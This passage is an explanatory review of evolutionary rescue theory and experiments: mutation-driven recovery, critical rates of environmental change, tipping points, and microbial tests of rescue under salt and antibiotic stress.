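N(t) ≈ N₀ × e^(−rt) + e^((s − r)t) / [2(s − r)]

The first term is the declining ordinary type and the second is the growing mutant. The population stops shrinking after ln(2rN₀)/s generations. If it starts at 10,000 individuals, with r at 0.01 and s at 0.02, it reaches a low of about 1,400, half of them mutants, after about 265 generations. It returns to its starting size after about 530 generations if crowding does not slow its growth.

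The division by 2(s − r) is needed because the formula covers only populations in which the mutant survives. A lineage that starts from one mutant and grows at s − r numbers e^((s − r)t) on average across all populations, including the 98% in which the mutant disappears. The other 2% contain all the surviving mutants, so they must hold 50 times the overall average. In these populations, the first few carriers happened to leave more offspring than expected, which got the lineage through the early generations, when it was most likely to die out. Orr and Unckless call this "oversampling" and credit the insight to Maynard Smith.

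Without the correction, the predicted low for a population with one initial mutant would be about 200 individuals at generation 460, instead of 1,400 at generation 265. Anyone who estimated the mutant's growth rate from its early rise only in populations that recovered would overestimate it. The number of mutants also varies widely among rescued populations, with a standard deviation about as large as the average, so the smooth curve describes few individual recoveries.

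Recovery takes longer when the mutation is new, because the population has to wait for it. In the equation for the low point, s replaces r inside the logarithm, so the population reaches a low of about 1,000 after about 300 generations. The decline rate no longer affects the timing, because two effects cancel. A faster decline slows the mutant's growth, but a successful mutation must also have arisen earlier, while there were enough individuals to produce one. Where rescue is unlikely and r is 0.01, half of the successful mutations arise in the first 69 generations.

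### How much stress one mutation can overcome

Orr and Unckless concluded in 2008 that populations are unlikely to survive a sudden change unless they are very large or their fitness falls only a little below one. According to the formula, when s is 0.02, a population of a million is almost certain to survive if r is 0.005 but has no chance if r is 0.02. The range of decline rates between these two outcomes is even narrower for larger populations.

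Small populations are unlikely to be rescued across nearly the whole range of r. For 10,000 individuals, the chance of rescue by new mutation reaches one half only when r falls below about 0.0006. A population declining that slowly would take about 16,000 generations to shrink to one individual, and few environments stay constant for that long.

These figures hold s constant, which is optimistic because harsher stress can also leave fewer mutations that would help. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* (Wahl and Campos, 2023) studies this with Ronald Fisher's 1930 model. In the model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, fitness falls with distance from the optimum, and a mutation is a step in a random direction. Stress puts the ordinary type farther from the optimum. Small steps go toward the optimum nearly half the time but don't get far enough,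 while large steps usually miss it. Mutations of intermediate size are therefore the most likely to save a population, and the chance of rescue drops considerably as the initial fitness loss grows.

Fisher's model allows unlimited different mutations, but resistance to a particular drug may depend on a handful. Wahl and Campos therefore drew 1,000 random sets of ten possible mutations and simulated 1,000 populations with each, all starting at an absolute fitness of 0.8. The average chance of rescue was about 36%, but it ranged from zero to near certainty across sets, and a substantial fraction of sets rarely or never allowed rescue. A higher mutation rate can't help if no available mutation restores growth, alone or in combination. In Orr and Unckless's formula, raising the mutation rate u always helps because a rescue mutation is assumed to exist.

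Social species may face a further limit. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* models populations that need a minimum number of individuals to cooperate. The mutants have to reach that number before the ordinary type falls below it. The time in which a rescuing mutation can arise is therefore roughly the time the ordinary type takes to fall to the minimum, minus the time the mutants take to grow to it. If the difference is zero or negative, new mutations cannot save the population at any mutation rate, and only mutants that were already common before the stress began could.

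### Postponed extinction

A mutation that slows the decline without reversing it delays extinction only slightly, as Gomulkiewicz and colleagues found in the work described earlier. They treated each genetic type as a separate lineage that grows or shrinks with random fluctuations, and compared the median time to extinction with and without a mutation carried by 1% of the population. The delay was well under one time unit per capita in all the cases they plotted. It is proportional to the mutation's initial frequency, which is low for a new mutation.

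Their equations can be applied to the earlier example of 1,000 individuals, in which the ordinary type has a fitness of 0.5 and a variant has 0.9. With a reproductive variance of one, the median time to extinction is about 11 generations if no individual carries the variant. One carrier adds about a fifth of a generation. Ten carriers add three generations, much less than the average curves suggested, because a small group of carriers tends to die out by chance before its expected number falls to one.

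The delay was also smallest in populations that were already shrinking. Improving the environment for every type at once also prolonged the life of thriving populations more than that of threatened ones that started at the same size. The populations most in need of extra time therefore gain the least. Replacing a large share of the individuals with a hardier type could help much more, but that would take an intervention, because new mutations can't do it.

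### Rescue in two steps

Extra time helps more if a second mutation can arise during it. In *Evolutionary rescue by aneuploidy in tumors exposed to anticancer drugs*, Stana, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) modelled tumours in which some cells are aneuploid, meaning they have an abnormal number of chromosomes. Aneuploid cells can tolerate a drug better than ordinary tumour cells, and cells become aneuploid far more often than they acquire a particular resistance mutation.

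In the main example, based partly on melanoma, drug-sensitive cells decline by 4% a day, aneuploid cells decline by 0.01% a day, and resistant cells grow by 1% a day. One division in 100 produces an aneuploid cell, and one in 10 million produces a resistance mutation. The calculated threshold tumour size, at which the chance of rescue is about 63%, is about 40 million cells without aneuploidy and about 4 million with it. The smaller size is close to that at which doctors can first detect many tumours.

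The reduction comes from the extra cell divisions that aneuploid cells go through. For every 100 divisions of sensitive cells, one aneuploid cell appears, and its descendants divide about 900 times before they die out. Each division is a chance for a resistance mutation, so most of the chances arise in these short-lived aneuploid lineages. This is consistent with the finding that new mutations hardly postpone extinction, because aneuploid cells are not rare in this model. A tumour of 10 million cells produces about 250,000 of them directly from sensitive cells.

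The benefit depends heavily on the growth rate of the aneuploid cells, which the researchers assumed for the example rather than measured. In a simulation where those cells declined by 2.5% a day, direct mutation of sensitive cells remained the most likely route to rescue. At that rate, an aneuploid cell's descendants go through only two or three divisions. The researchers also used published data to make rough estimates of growth rates for three aneuploid breast cancer lines. One could grow under the drug without further mutation. The other two declined by about 2% and 3% a day, too quickly to be of much use as a first step. Nobody knows how common nearly stationary aneuploid cells are in patients.

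Two-step rescue can also be very slow. When tumours well below the threshold do recover, the average wait for the resistance mutation is about 10,000 days, or 27 years, so some of the relapses the model counts would come decades after treatment. Sensitive cells stop producing successful mutants after about 100 days, so any later rescue has to come from the aneuploid cells.

### Raising the mutation rate

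Since the supply of mutants is N₀u, a higher mutation rate could also improve a population's odds of rescue. Some bacteria, called mutators, mutate unusually fast, usually because they have lost a gene for correcting errors in copied DNA. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* mutate up to 1,000 times as fast as typical laboratory strains. Most mutations are harmful or useless, so mutators tend to do badly in a stable environment.

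Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, modelled a population of up to 10,000 individuals in an environment that worsens over time. In their simulations, mutators never took over in a constant environment. They sometimes did under stress, because when a rescue mutation arises in a mutator, the descendants that replace the population inherit both the mutation and the faulty repair gene.

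Suppose mutators make up 5% of the population from the start and mutate five times as fast as the rest. If the harm from mutations is negligible, the supply of mutants rises by 20%, and when survival is unlikely, so does the chance of rescue. At the mutation rates typical of *E. coli*, the full model comes close to this prediction. The gain is useful but small in absolute terms, raising a 2% chance of rescue to 2.4%.

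Mutators that arose only during the decline raised the chance of rescue by up to 40% in the range that Tuffaha and Wahl explored. The gain was largest when the ordinary type had an intermediate mutation rate. When that rate was high, the extra harmful mutations outweighed the extra useful ones. In the model, growth falls in proportion to the mutation rate and reaches zero at one mutation per genome per generation, so a mutator with five times the ordinary rate cannot grow if the ordinary rate is 0.2 or more. The exact rate at which the harm outweighs the benefit depends on this assumed reduction in growth.

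Rescue by a newly arisen mutator requires two mutations in sequence, one that breaks the repair gene and one that restores growth. Tuffaha and Wahl found that populations with low mutation rates were likely to acquire both only when the environment worsened very slowly.

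## When the environment keeps changing

After a sudden environmental shift, the optimum stays at its new value, and a population only has to get close to it in time. A warming climate moves the optimum a little every generation, so the population never finishes adapting. Its survival depends on how fast it can keep evolving without shrinking.

In the usual model, the optimal trait value moves by v units per generation. The model's main result is the critical rate of change, v_c, which is the fastest steady change a population can follow indefinitely. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, credit this result to Lynch and Lande (1993) and to Bürger and Lynch (1995). The formula for v_c does not include the population's starting size, which matters greatly after a sudden shift.

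### The steady lag and the critical rate

The fitness curve is the same as in the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model. The heritable variance, V_A, equals h² × V_P, and γ (gamma) stands for 1/(V_P + ω), so a larger γ means stronger selection. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Each generation, the optimum moves away by v and the average trait moves towards it by V_A × γ × lag. A population that starts at the optimum falls behind at first, but a larger lag brings stronger selection, so the trait speeds up until it moves as fast as the optimum. From then on the lag stays at v/(V_A × γ).
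2. The lag load at that distance is half of γ times the square of the lag, or v²/(2 × V_A² × γ).
3. The population can grow only if the lag load is smaller than the adapted growth rate, g. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives

v_c = V_A × √(2γg)

Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, state the same condition in other symbols.

One of the earlier examples had V_P = 1, ω = 4, a heritability of 0.25 and g = 0.1. These values give V_A = 0.25 and γ = 0.2, so the population can follow an optimum that moves 0.05 standard deviations of the trait per generation, at a lag of one standard deviation.

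| Speed of the optimum | Steady lag | Lag load | Growth rate | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.036 | +3.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0 | none |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.144 | −0.044 | −4.3% |

At 0.06 the population is doomed, but this takes a long time to show. If it starts at the optimum, its growth rate stays positive for about 35 generations, until its lag reaches one unit. If it numbers 1,000 at that point, the equations predict that it will take about another 180 generations to fall to one individual. A real population would probably decline faster once it entered an extinction vortex.

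Once the lag is steady, the average trait moves exactly as fast as the optimum in all three rows, so a biologist who measured only the trait would see even the doomed population keeping pace. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) warn in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* that a population can also change at a steady pace while its lag is still growing, and that field researchers seldom know where the optimum is. It is therefore better to measure absolute fitness than the trait alone.

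Gradual change is much milder than sudden change over the same total distance. The same population fell 12.6-fold after a sudden shift of 2.24 units. An optimum moving at 0.06 units per generation takes 37 generations to cover that distance, and if it then stopped, the population would hardly have declined. The population dies out at this rate because the optimum keeps moving.

### How much heritable variation is enough

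Gomulkiewicz and Houle rearranged the formula to show that a population needs a heritable variance of at least v/√(2γg) to follow an optimum moving at rate v. In the example, an optimum moving at 0.06 requires a heritability of 0.3, and one moving at 0.2 requires a heritability of 1. Heritability can't exceed 1, so no population with this fitness curve and variance could follow an optimum that moves faster than 0.2.

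They estimated this ceiling for real species from rough median values of published measurements of selection. With an average fitness of 2, the ceiling was about half a standard deviation per generation. Traits related to fitness have an average heritability of about 0.2 to 0.3, which would put the critical rate at 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations per generation. But almost a fifth of the published heritability estimates are below 0.1, which would put the rate under 0.05.

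Estimates of this kind depend on how fast the populations were growing, which the selection studies did not report, so the fitness of 2 was an assumption. If the populations were only replacing themselves, the same equation gives a ceiling of 0.12 and a critical rate of about 0.03 at a heritability of 0.25.

Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals. They drew heritability, mutation and trait variance from distributions based on field and laboratory measurements, and moved the optimum at a different speed for each population. About 5% of the populations kept up for all 240,000 generations. The median population lasted 141 generations, which is an optimistic estimate because the simulation restored each population to full size every generation. When the researchers treated the loss of half the population in one generation as fatal, the median fell to 47 generations.

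The populations that kept up changed at a median of 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or 1.9% after a correction for their unusually high supply of mutations. These are typical rates among survivors, not limits, since some populations could have followed a faster-moving optimum. But the theoretical critical rate, calculated for the same populations, had a median of 2.2%. Pagel and colleagues conclude that species can mostly sustain no more than 2–4%. In 1995, Bürger and Lynch had suggested about 10%, though they thought the limit could be as low as 1%.

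All these figures are for a single trait. Gomulkiewicz and Houle extended the condition to many traits. A population may have plenty of variation in each trait but very little in some combination of them. If the optimum moves in that direction, the population can die out even though every trait looks heritable on its own. Bürger and Krall simulated genes that affect two traits, with a moving optimum for one and a fixed optimum for the other. Stronger selection on the second trait always hastened extinction, partly because mutations that improved the first trait tended to disturb the second.

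### When the variance changes

The formula holds V_A constant, but a moving optimum can raise it by favouring mutations that selection used to remove. Bürger and Krall report that this happens in sexually reproducing populations of more than a few hundred individuals, which then last longer than the formula suggests. With the mutation and selection values in their simulations, their approximation gives at least a 2.5-fold increase in V_A in a very large population, and v_c rises by the same factor because it is proportional to V_A. The increase is usually absent in asexual populations, and it is small or absent when the genes behind the trait are inherited together as a block.

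Stronger selection has two opposing effects on the critical rate. It makes a population respond faster to a given lag, but it also uses up variation. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, modelled both effects in asexual plankton, with mutation replacing the variation that selection removes. In their model the two effects cancel exactly, so the critical rate depends on the supply of new variation from mutation and on the adapted growth rate, but not on the strength of selection.

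More heritable variance also helps only up to a point, because it adds to the variance load. Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* that populations with intermediate variance under moderately strong selection are the most likely to persist.

Plasticity could raise the critical rate much more. If individuals adjust at once to half of each generation's change, evolution has to supply only the other half, and the population can follow an environment that changes twice as fast. If they adjust to 90% of it, the population can follow one that changes ten times as fast. This explains why plasticity makes such a large difference in the predictions that Pagel and colleagues quote for the great tit, a woodland bird that lays earlier in warm springs. In one model, the bird can cope with nearly 0.5°C of warming a year, but only 0.028°C without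 plasticity.

Pagel and colleagues are sceptical of such figures. The model assumes that plasticity does not itself reduce fitness and that birds will respond to extreme temperatures as they do to ordinary ones. The benefit is also very sensitive to how closely the plastic response matches the optimum. If the response fell from 95% to 80% of the required adjustment, the tolerable rate of change would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

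### Tipping points

The critical-rate formula also requires selection to keep strengthening as the lag grows. The bell-shaped fitness curve guarantees this, because the logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum. *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment* (2017) points out that all predictions of critical rates had effectively assumed this curve. It is a good approximation near the optimum, whatever the true shape, but populations on the way to extinction are far from the optimum, where there is little evidence about the shape.

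Klausmeier and colleagues describe a plausible alternative in which the birth rate follows a bell curve around the optimum and the death rate stays constant. Births can't be negative, so the growth rate can't fall below minus the death rate. Far from the optimum, nearly all individuals have almost no offspring, and being slightly closer brings little advantage, so selection is weak where the population most needs to evolve.

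The table compares the two curves using their parameter values: a maximum birth rate of 1, a death rate of 0.1 and a heritable variance of 1. The model runs in continuous time, so speeds and growth rates are per unit of time.

| Lag | Speed of evolution (standard curve) | Growth rate (standard curve) | Speed of evolution (bell-shaped births) | Growth rate (bell-shaped births) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
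| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | −1.10 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

With the standard curve, the critical rate is 1.34. With bell-shaped births, the trait's maximum rate of evolution is 0.61, reached at a lag of one. If the optimum moves faster than that, the lag grows without limit. This evolutionary tipping point is here less than half the standard critical rate.

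Extinction would be hard to predict from population counts. As its lag passes one, a population is still growing at 0.51, more than half its maximum rate, but it is already certain to die out if the optimum is moving at 0.65.

Even below the tipping point, a population is safe only while its lag is small. If the optimum moves at 0.5, the population settles at a lag of about 0.6 and recovers from small disturbances. But if a few extreme years push its lag beyond about 1.47, it evolves more slowly than the optimum moves and never catches up. Slowing the environmental change may then not be enough. A population that has fallen two units behind can catch up only if the optimum slows to below 0.27, although it could have kept up with a speed of 0.6 if it had stayed close. Klausmeier and colleagues give this hysteresis as one reason tipping points are a problem for conservation.

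Crowding can also create a tipping point, in this case above the standard critical rate. In another of their models, selection acts through deaths, and crowding multiplies those deaths. A dense population therefore experiences stronger selection and keeps a smaller lag, which keeps it dense. When the standard critical rate is 1.34 and the optimum moves at 1.8, a large population can persist but a small one dies out. At 2.5, both die out. When crowding and the trait affect births instead, the feedback reverses and the critical rate stays at 1.34. In the simulations of sudden shifts described earlier, crowding was always harmful, so its effect seems to depend on both the kind of change and the stage of life at which selection acts.

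### Slower deterioration and rescue mutants

Slow change also helps a population that depends on a single mutation, although such a population has no lag to keep steady. Marrec and Bitbol (2020), in *Adapt or perish*, modelled microbes whose ordinary type divides more and more slowly as the environment changes. Its division rate falls along an S-shaped curve from the normal value towards zero, and it always dies out eventually. One kind of mutant divides at half the normal rate in any environment, so it divides more slowly than the ordinary type before the midpoint of the change and faster after it.

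They found that rescue became likely at smaller population sizes, or lower mutation rates, when the deterioration was slower. A calculation from their equations shows why. With the midpoint at 1,000 time units and a death rate of 0.1, the ordinary type can replace itself until about time 1,550 if the decline is gentle, but only until about 1,250 if it is twice as steep. Between the midpoint and that time, the mutant already has the advantage and the ordinary type is still numerous enough to produce more mutants. An abrupt change would eliminate this interval.

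A mutant is more likely to establish if it arises late. Early mutants compete with a large and still healthy population, while one that appears just before the ordinary type dies out has an 80% chance of establishing. But few cells are left to produce mutants by then, so the chance of rescue depends on how long the population stays in the middle period, when new mutants are both reasonably common and reasonably likely to succeed.

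This kind of rescue is permanent because the mutant is unaffected by how far the environment changes. In the moving-optimum model, however, any benefit from a mutation is temporary.

### Random fluctuations

Real environments also vary from year to year around any trend. According to Bürger and Krall, mild random fluctuations can shorten the average time to extinction tenfold or more, compared with an optimum that moves smoothly. The effect is strongest in populations that would otherwise last several thousand generations, so trends and fluctuations that each look harmless can be dangerous together.

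Whether evolution helps a population cope with the fluctuations themselves depends on how long they last. If good and bad years come at random, a population that adapts to this year's conditions may be worse off next year, and extra heritable variance can slightly reduce its fitness. If similar years come in runs, the population has time to adapt to them. But Chevin and Bridle note that such runs also make outcomes more variable, so some populations go extinct that would have survived under average conditions. A lucky run of mild years can also save a population that would otherwise probably have gone extinct.

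Marrec and Bank (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, found a similar reversal in a model that alternates between good and harsh periods. In a typical case, a population of 90 could survive for about 45 time units under harsh conditions. Irregular timing made rescue less likely when harsh periods were shorter than that on average, because an occasional long one could kill the population, but more likely when they were longer, because the population could survive an occasional short one.

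### When the change itself accelerates

So far the optimum has moved at a constant average speed. If it accelerates, a population may keep up with it for a while and then fall behind. The result below is derived from the critical-rate formula and is not a published finding.

Suppose the speed of the optimum starts at v₀ and doubles every D generations, while v_c stays fixed. The speed reaches v_c after

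D × log₂(v_c/v₀)

generations, where log₂ counts doublings. Multiplying v_c by m postpones the crossing by D × log₂(m), whatever the starting speed. With v₀ at 0.01, v_c at 0.05 and a doubling every 20 generations, the crossing comes after 46 generations. Improvements in the critical rate then buy the following amounts of time:

| Critical rate multiplied by | Crossing postponed by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 generations |
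| 4 | 40 generations |
| 10 | 66 generations |
| 1,000 | 199 generations |

Raising the example's heritability from 0.25 to 1, the highest possible value, would quadruple the critical rate and so gain 40 generations.

The population doesn't start to shrink at the crossing, because the lag takes time to build up. In this example, the growth rate turns negative after about 62 generations instead of 46. A population that evolves faster has a shorter delay, since its lag stays closer to the steady value. Doubling the heritable variance therefore postpones the decline by about 13 generations rather than the full 20.

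A population can keep up indefinitely only if its critical rate, v_c, doubles at least as often as the speed of the optimum. If v_c doubled every 40 generations while the speed doubled every 20, the speed would exceed v_c after 93 generations instead of 46. v_c cannot keep doubling for long, because although a moving optimum can raise heritable variance for a time, the mutation rate limits the increase, and heritability cannot exceed one. A species facing accelerating change therefore survives only if the change slows or stops before the species lags too far behind the optimum.

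## Rescue experiments in yeast and bacteria

Biologists have tested these models mostly on microbes. With a pipetting robot, a researcher can expose hundreds of populations to the same stress and count how many die out. Yeast can divide every two hours and some bacteria every 40 minutes, so a hundred generations fit into a month.

In many of the experiments, researchers grow each population in a small vial or well and move a fraction of it to fresh medium every few days. They count a population as extinct when it stops growing or when they can no longer find living cells.

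### Population size

In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez ran what was probably the first deliberate test of the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model. They put hundreds of populations of budding yeast into salt concentrations that normally kill it, and varied the starting number of cells. The surviving populations followed the U-shaped curve and could recover within 25 generations. Populations that started below a certain size rarely survived.

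As Uecker, Osmond and colleagues explain in the review *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, Bell and Gonzalez used the shape of the curve to estimate p₀, the share of cells that were already resistant before salt was added. They also estimated p₀ by growing cells on plates, and the two estimates were consistent. In theory, rescue becomes unlikely when populations start with fewer than about one resistant cell on average (p₀N₀ < 1, where N₀ is the starting population size), and the experiment matched this prediction.

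The threshold is gradual. If resistant cells are scattered at random among the populations and every one establishes rather than dying out by chance, about 10% of populations survive when the average is 0.1 resistant cells, 63% when it is one, and 95% when it is three. Survival goes from rare to almost certain over a 30-fold range of starting sizes. If only one in ten resistant cells established, the threshold would be ten times higher, so the match with the prediction suggests that most resistant yeast cells did establish.

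Ramsayer and colleagues varied population size in bacteria. They grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in wells of 0.2 or 1.5 millilitres, added streptomycin at one of four doses, and followed the populations for 86 hours. They had also measured how often the bacteria mutate to resistance, at about one cell in 4 billion. The middle two rows of the table follow from that rate and from the cell densities they reported:

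| | Small wells (0.2 ml) | Large wells (1.5 ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells at the start | 0.4–1 billion | 3–7.5 billion |
| Expected resistance mutations | 0.1–0.25 | 0.8–1.9 |
| Populations expected to have at least one | 10–22% | 53–85% |
| Populations that survived | 3 of 47 (6%) | 25 of 48 (52%) |

Survival was close to the lower end of the expected range in the large wells and a little below it in the small ones, roughly as expected if chance eliminated some of the resistant cells. The two groups are also consistent with each other. If every cell has the same tiny chance of starting a recovery, then based on the large wells, about four of the 47 small populations should survive, and three did. The paper reports 29 survivors in total, one more than the sum of its separate counts, but the difference is too small to matter here.

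The small populations were in 96-well plates and the large ones in 24-well plates, so the shape of the wells may also have had some effect. The researchers could not detect fewer than 66 cells in a small well or 500 in a large one, so a few populations they counted as extinct may have had survivors.

A larger starting population can also improve the quality of a recovery. Uecker and colleagues cite a 2010 yeast experiment in which the mutants that established in larger populations had higher average and maximum growth rates. When more mutants compete, the one that takes over is likely to be fitter.

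### Genetic variation

Larger populations usually contain more variation, so an experiment that changes only population size can't separate the effects of size and variation. In another experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues separated them by varying the diversity of 60 treated populations, all grown in the same volume. They first let eight populations evolve for about 100 generations without streptomycin, then mixed them. They started half of the treated populations from samples of the mixture and each of the others from a single cell taken from it. After 53 hours with streptomycin, 60–80% of the diverse populations had recovered, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of the clonal ones.

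Most of this advantage probably came from starting with more resistant cells, not from diversity in general. The diverse populations contained more than ten times as many on average. Ten times as many independent chances of rescue should have raised survival from 40% to over 99%, but the observed increase corresponds to only two or three times as many. A few of the diverse populations may have held most of the resistant cells, which would raise the average without helping the others. Some of the extra mutants may also have grown too poorly to save a population.

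The timing of the recoveries suggests that many of the resistant cells were present before the drug. A single cell needs 31 doublings to produce 2 billion descendants, which takes about 21 hours at the fastest growth rate the researchers measured. This fits well within the 53 hours, even if growth starts slowly. The researchers could not rule out new mutations, especially in populations that fell to very low numbers and recovered late.

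Crossing two species is another way to increase variation. Stelkens, Brockhurst and colleagues (2014), in *Hybridization facilitates evolutionary rescue*, crossed yeast strains within one species and between two species whose genomes differ by about 14%. They founded 960 populations with about ten second-generation offspring each and every three days moved them to a new plate at a hundredfold dilution. They raised the salt concentration in steps from zero to 40, 80, 120 and 160 grams per litre. A larger share of the hybrid populations survived at high salt.

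Hybrids had no significant advantage over non-hybrids in the first generation, when all offspring of two pure strains are genetically the same apart from new mutations. The next generation inherits different combinations of genes. The hybrids' later advantage therefore seems to come from differences between individuals, which selection can act on, and not simply from being hybrids.

Every population was extinct by the ninth plate. Hybrids that kept growing through three plates at 120 grams had probably adapted to that concentration, since dilution would soon have eliminated a population that did not grow. But their extra genetic variation did not save any of them at 160 grams. Results also differed significantly among populations from the same cross, probably because ten founders carry only a small sample of the cross's variation.

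Sexual reproduction can produce new combinations of genes throughout an experiment. In *Evolutionary rescue of sexual and asexual populations in a deteriorating environment*, Lachapelle and Bell (2012) exposed populations of *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled alga, to salt levels that rose from fresh water to the limits of marine conditions. In the long run, the populations that started with high diversity and could reproduce only sexually did best. They had done most of their adapting by about halfway through the experiment, which suggests that the variants that helped at moderate salt levels also helped at lethal ones.

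Uecker and colleagues note that sex slowed adaptation early in the same experiment, perhaps because it broke up useful combinations of genes as well as creating them. In a 2023 experiment with the same alga, populations that always reproduced sexually did best at intermediate speeds of change, while those that alternated between sexual and asexual reproduction did best at the fastest speed.

These experiments may make sex look more useful than it would be in a real decline. When few algae are left, their sex cells may fail to meet. The researchers often avoided this problem by stopping the sexual cycles once conditions became stressful or numbers fell too low.

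A 2024 experiment found that diploid yeast, which has two copies of each gene, was less likely to be rescued when the useful mutation was recessive. One copy of a recessive mutation gives little or no protection, so a new mutant cell is hardly better off than its neighbours until it acquires a second copy.

### Harsher and faster stress

The dose of streptomycin made no significant difference to survival in either of Ramsayer and colleagues' experiments, which seems to contradict the prediction that harsher stress makes rescue less likely. However, in the experiment with two population sizes, the resistant cells could grow at 200 micrograms per millilitre, twice the highest dose the populations had faced. If one mutation protects a cell at every dose, a higher dose does not reduce the number of useful mutations. It can still leave less time for new ones to arise, but this matters little if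 resistant cells are already present.

With other drugs, the dose does change the number of useful mutations. Uecker and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that spread *E. coli* on plates containing the antibiotic nalidixic acid and counted the plates on which no colonies grew. If that share is P₀ and each plate receives N cells, the mutation rate to resistance is

u = −ln(P₀)/N

This rate fell steadily as the concentration rose, because fewer mutations could protect a cell against higher doses. The share of plates with at least one colony, 1 − P₀, is also the chance of rescue on a plate. Microbiologists have used such tests for decades to measure mutation rates, so existing records could provide much data on rescue.

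Evidence that slower environmental change helps populations survive is older than the theory. In an experiment published in 1887, William Dallinger had to raise the temperature slowly to keep his populations of single-celled organisms from dying out. Uecker and colleagues list later experiments with viruses, bacteria, yeast and algae in which populations survived more often, or for longer, when the environment changed more slowly or by less.

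Slow change gives a population more time to adapt, and it can also allow genetic solutions that sudden change rules out. Haley Lindsey and colleagues found this in 2013 with *E. coli* in antibiotic concentrations that rose quickly or slowly. According to the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013), some mutations that arose during a gradual increase enabled later mutations to protect the bacteria at high concentrations. When the researchers put populations straight into a high concentration, only single mutations that gave enough protection by themselves could save them.

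Suppose a cell needs two mutations to survive a high dose of a drug, and each mutation arises in one cell in 100 million. A population of a billion cells contains about ten cells with the first mutation, but a cell that acquires both independently appears in only one in 10 million such populations. Under a low dose, cells with the first mutation have an advantage and can take over the population. Once there are a billion of them, about ten also carry the second. Raising the dose gradually opens this route only if the first mutation is useful at the lower dose, which depends on the drug and on how the mutations interact. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment can't show how common such routes are in other species.

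Slow change can also remove useful variants. In a 2018 experiment that Uecker and colleagues cite, some genotypes that could tolerate high stress did poorly at lower levels, so selection eliminated them as the environment gradually deteriorated. A sudden change would have favoured them immediately. Slower change is therefore more likely to help a population that has to wait for new mutations than one that already contains the variant it needs.

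### Dispersal between populations

In *Adaptation and evolutionary rescue in metapopulations experiencing environmental deterioration*, Bell and Gonzalez (2011) tested the speed of environmental deterioration and dispersal together. A metapopulation is a group of separate populations linked by individuals that move between them. Each plate held 60 yeast populations, with no salt at one end and a high concentration at the other. The salt level stayed the same, rose slowly or rose quickly, and the researchers moved cells to nearby wells, across the whole plate or not at all. Each of the nine combinations had four plates, making 2,160 populations. *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment* (Gonzalez and Bell, 2011) describes the set-up in more detail.

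Adaptation was most likely when the salt rose slowly and cells moved to nearby wells. The researchers then raised the salt abruptly, and survival depended on how fast the salt had risen before and how the cells had dispersed. Small populations at the salty edge of the range adapted surprisingly often. In the many-gene model, small size and strong stress both reduce the chance of survival, but these populations could receive cells already adapted to somewhat lower salt.

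Some of the survival under dispersal could have been demographic rather than evolutionary rescue. The final abrupt increase helps to rule this out, because cells that could not tolerate the new level could not have restored growth, however many there were. But populations on the same plate were not independent when cells moved between them, so for questions about dispersal, the number of replicates is closer to four (the plates) than to 240 (the wells).

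A later model of dispersal predicted that movement across the whole range would help more than local movement, the opposite of the yeast result. Uecker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. In the experiment, local movement carried cells only one step up the salt gradient, while in the model it went both ways. The model also had only two kinds of environment, one benign and one harsh, whereas in the experiment a mutant that tolerated slightly more salt might still die if moved to a much saltier well.

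Dispersal can help populations, but too much can prevent adaptation. In an experiment on bacteria adapting to an antibiotic, populations became denser when more cells arrived from a drug-free source. In a similar experiment with viruses adapting to a new bacterial host, strong immigration prevented adaptation, perhaps because the new arrivals crowded out the adapted viruses. Bell and Gonzalez varied where cells moved but not how many, so their experiment can't show how much dispersal is harmful.

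### Earlier exposure to stress

If the variants that help a population survive mild stress also help it survive severe stress, earlier exposure to mild stress should prepare it for a sudden change. Gonzalez and Bell (2013) tested this in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, using hundreds of populations of the yeasts *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* and *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. They kept the populations in various non-lethal salt concentrations for about 100 generations, then moved them to 150 grams of salt per litre, a concentration that killed the ancestral yeast.

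*S. cerevisiae* survived more often after greater earlier exposure to salt, but *S. paradoxus* survived less often. Earlier stress can spread useful variants, but it also shrinks the population, which reduces the supply of new mutations. The balance between these effects may differ between species, although the experiment does not establish that this caused the opposite results.

Among the survivors of both species, the populations that grew best had either been large and lived with less than 20 grams of salt per litre, or been small and adapted to more than 80 grams. This fits the researchers' earlier idea that large populations benefit from having many mutations, while highly stressed ones benefit because more of their mutations are useful. Populations at intermediate levels may have neither advantage.

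Earlier exposure to a different kind of stress is even harder to interpret. In some of the experiments that Uecker and colleagues review, it slowed later adaptation or made short-term survival less likely. In others, it sped up adaptation. In one yeast experiment, fewer of the previously exposed populations survived the first days of the new stress, but those that did were more likely to recover.

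These differences make it hard to predict the effect of past stress without knowing which variants it favoured. A population that has survived mild stress may be better prepared for later stress, or it may have already lost numbers and variation it would need.

### Signs of rescue before numbers recover

Ramsayer and colleagues found that, over the first 22 hours, diverse populations that later recovered declined more slowly than those that later died out. In the large wells of the experiment on population size, the difference appeared between 23 and 48 hours and was greatest at the higher doses.

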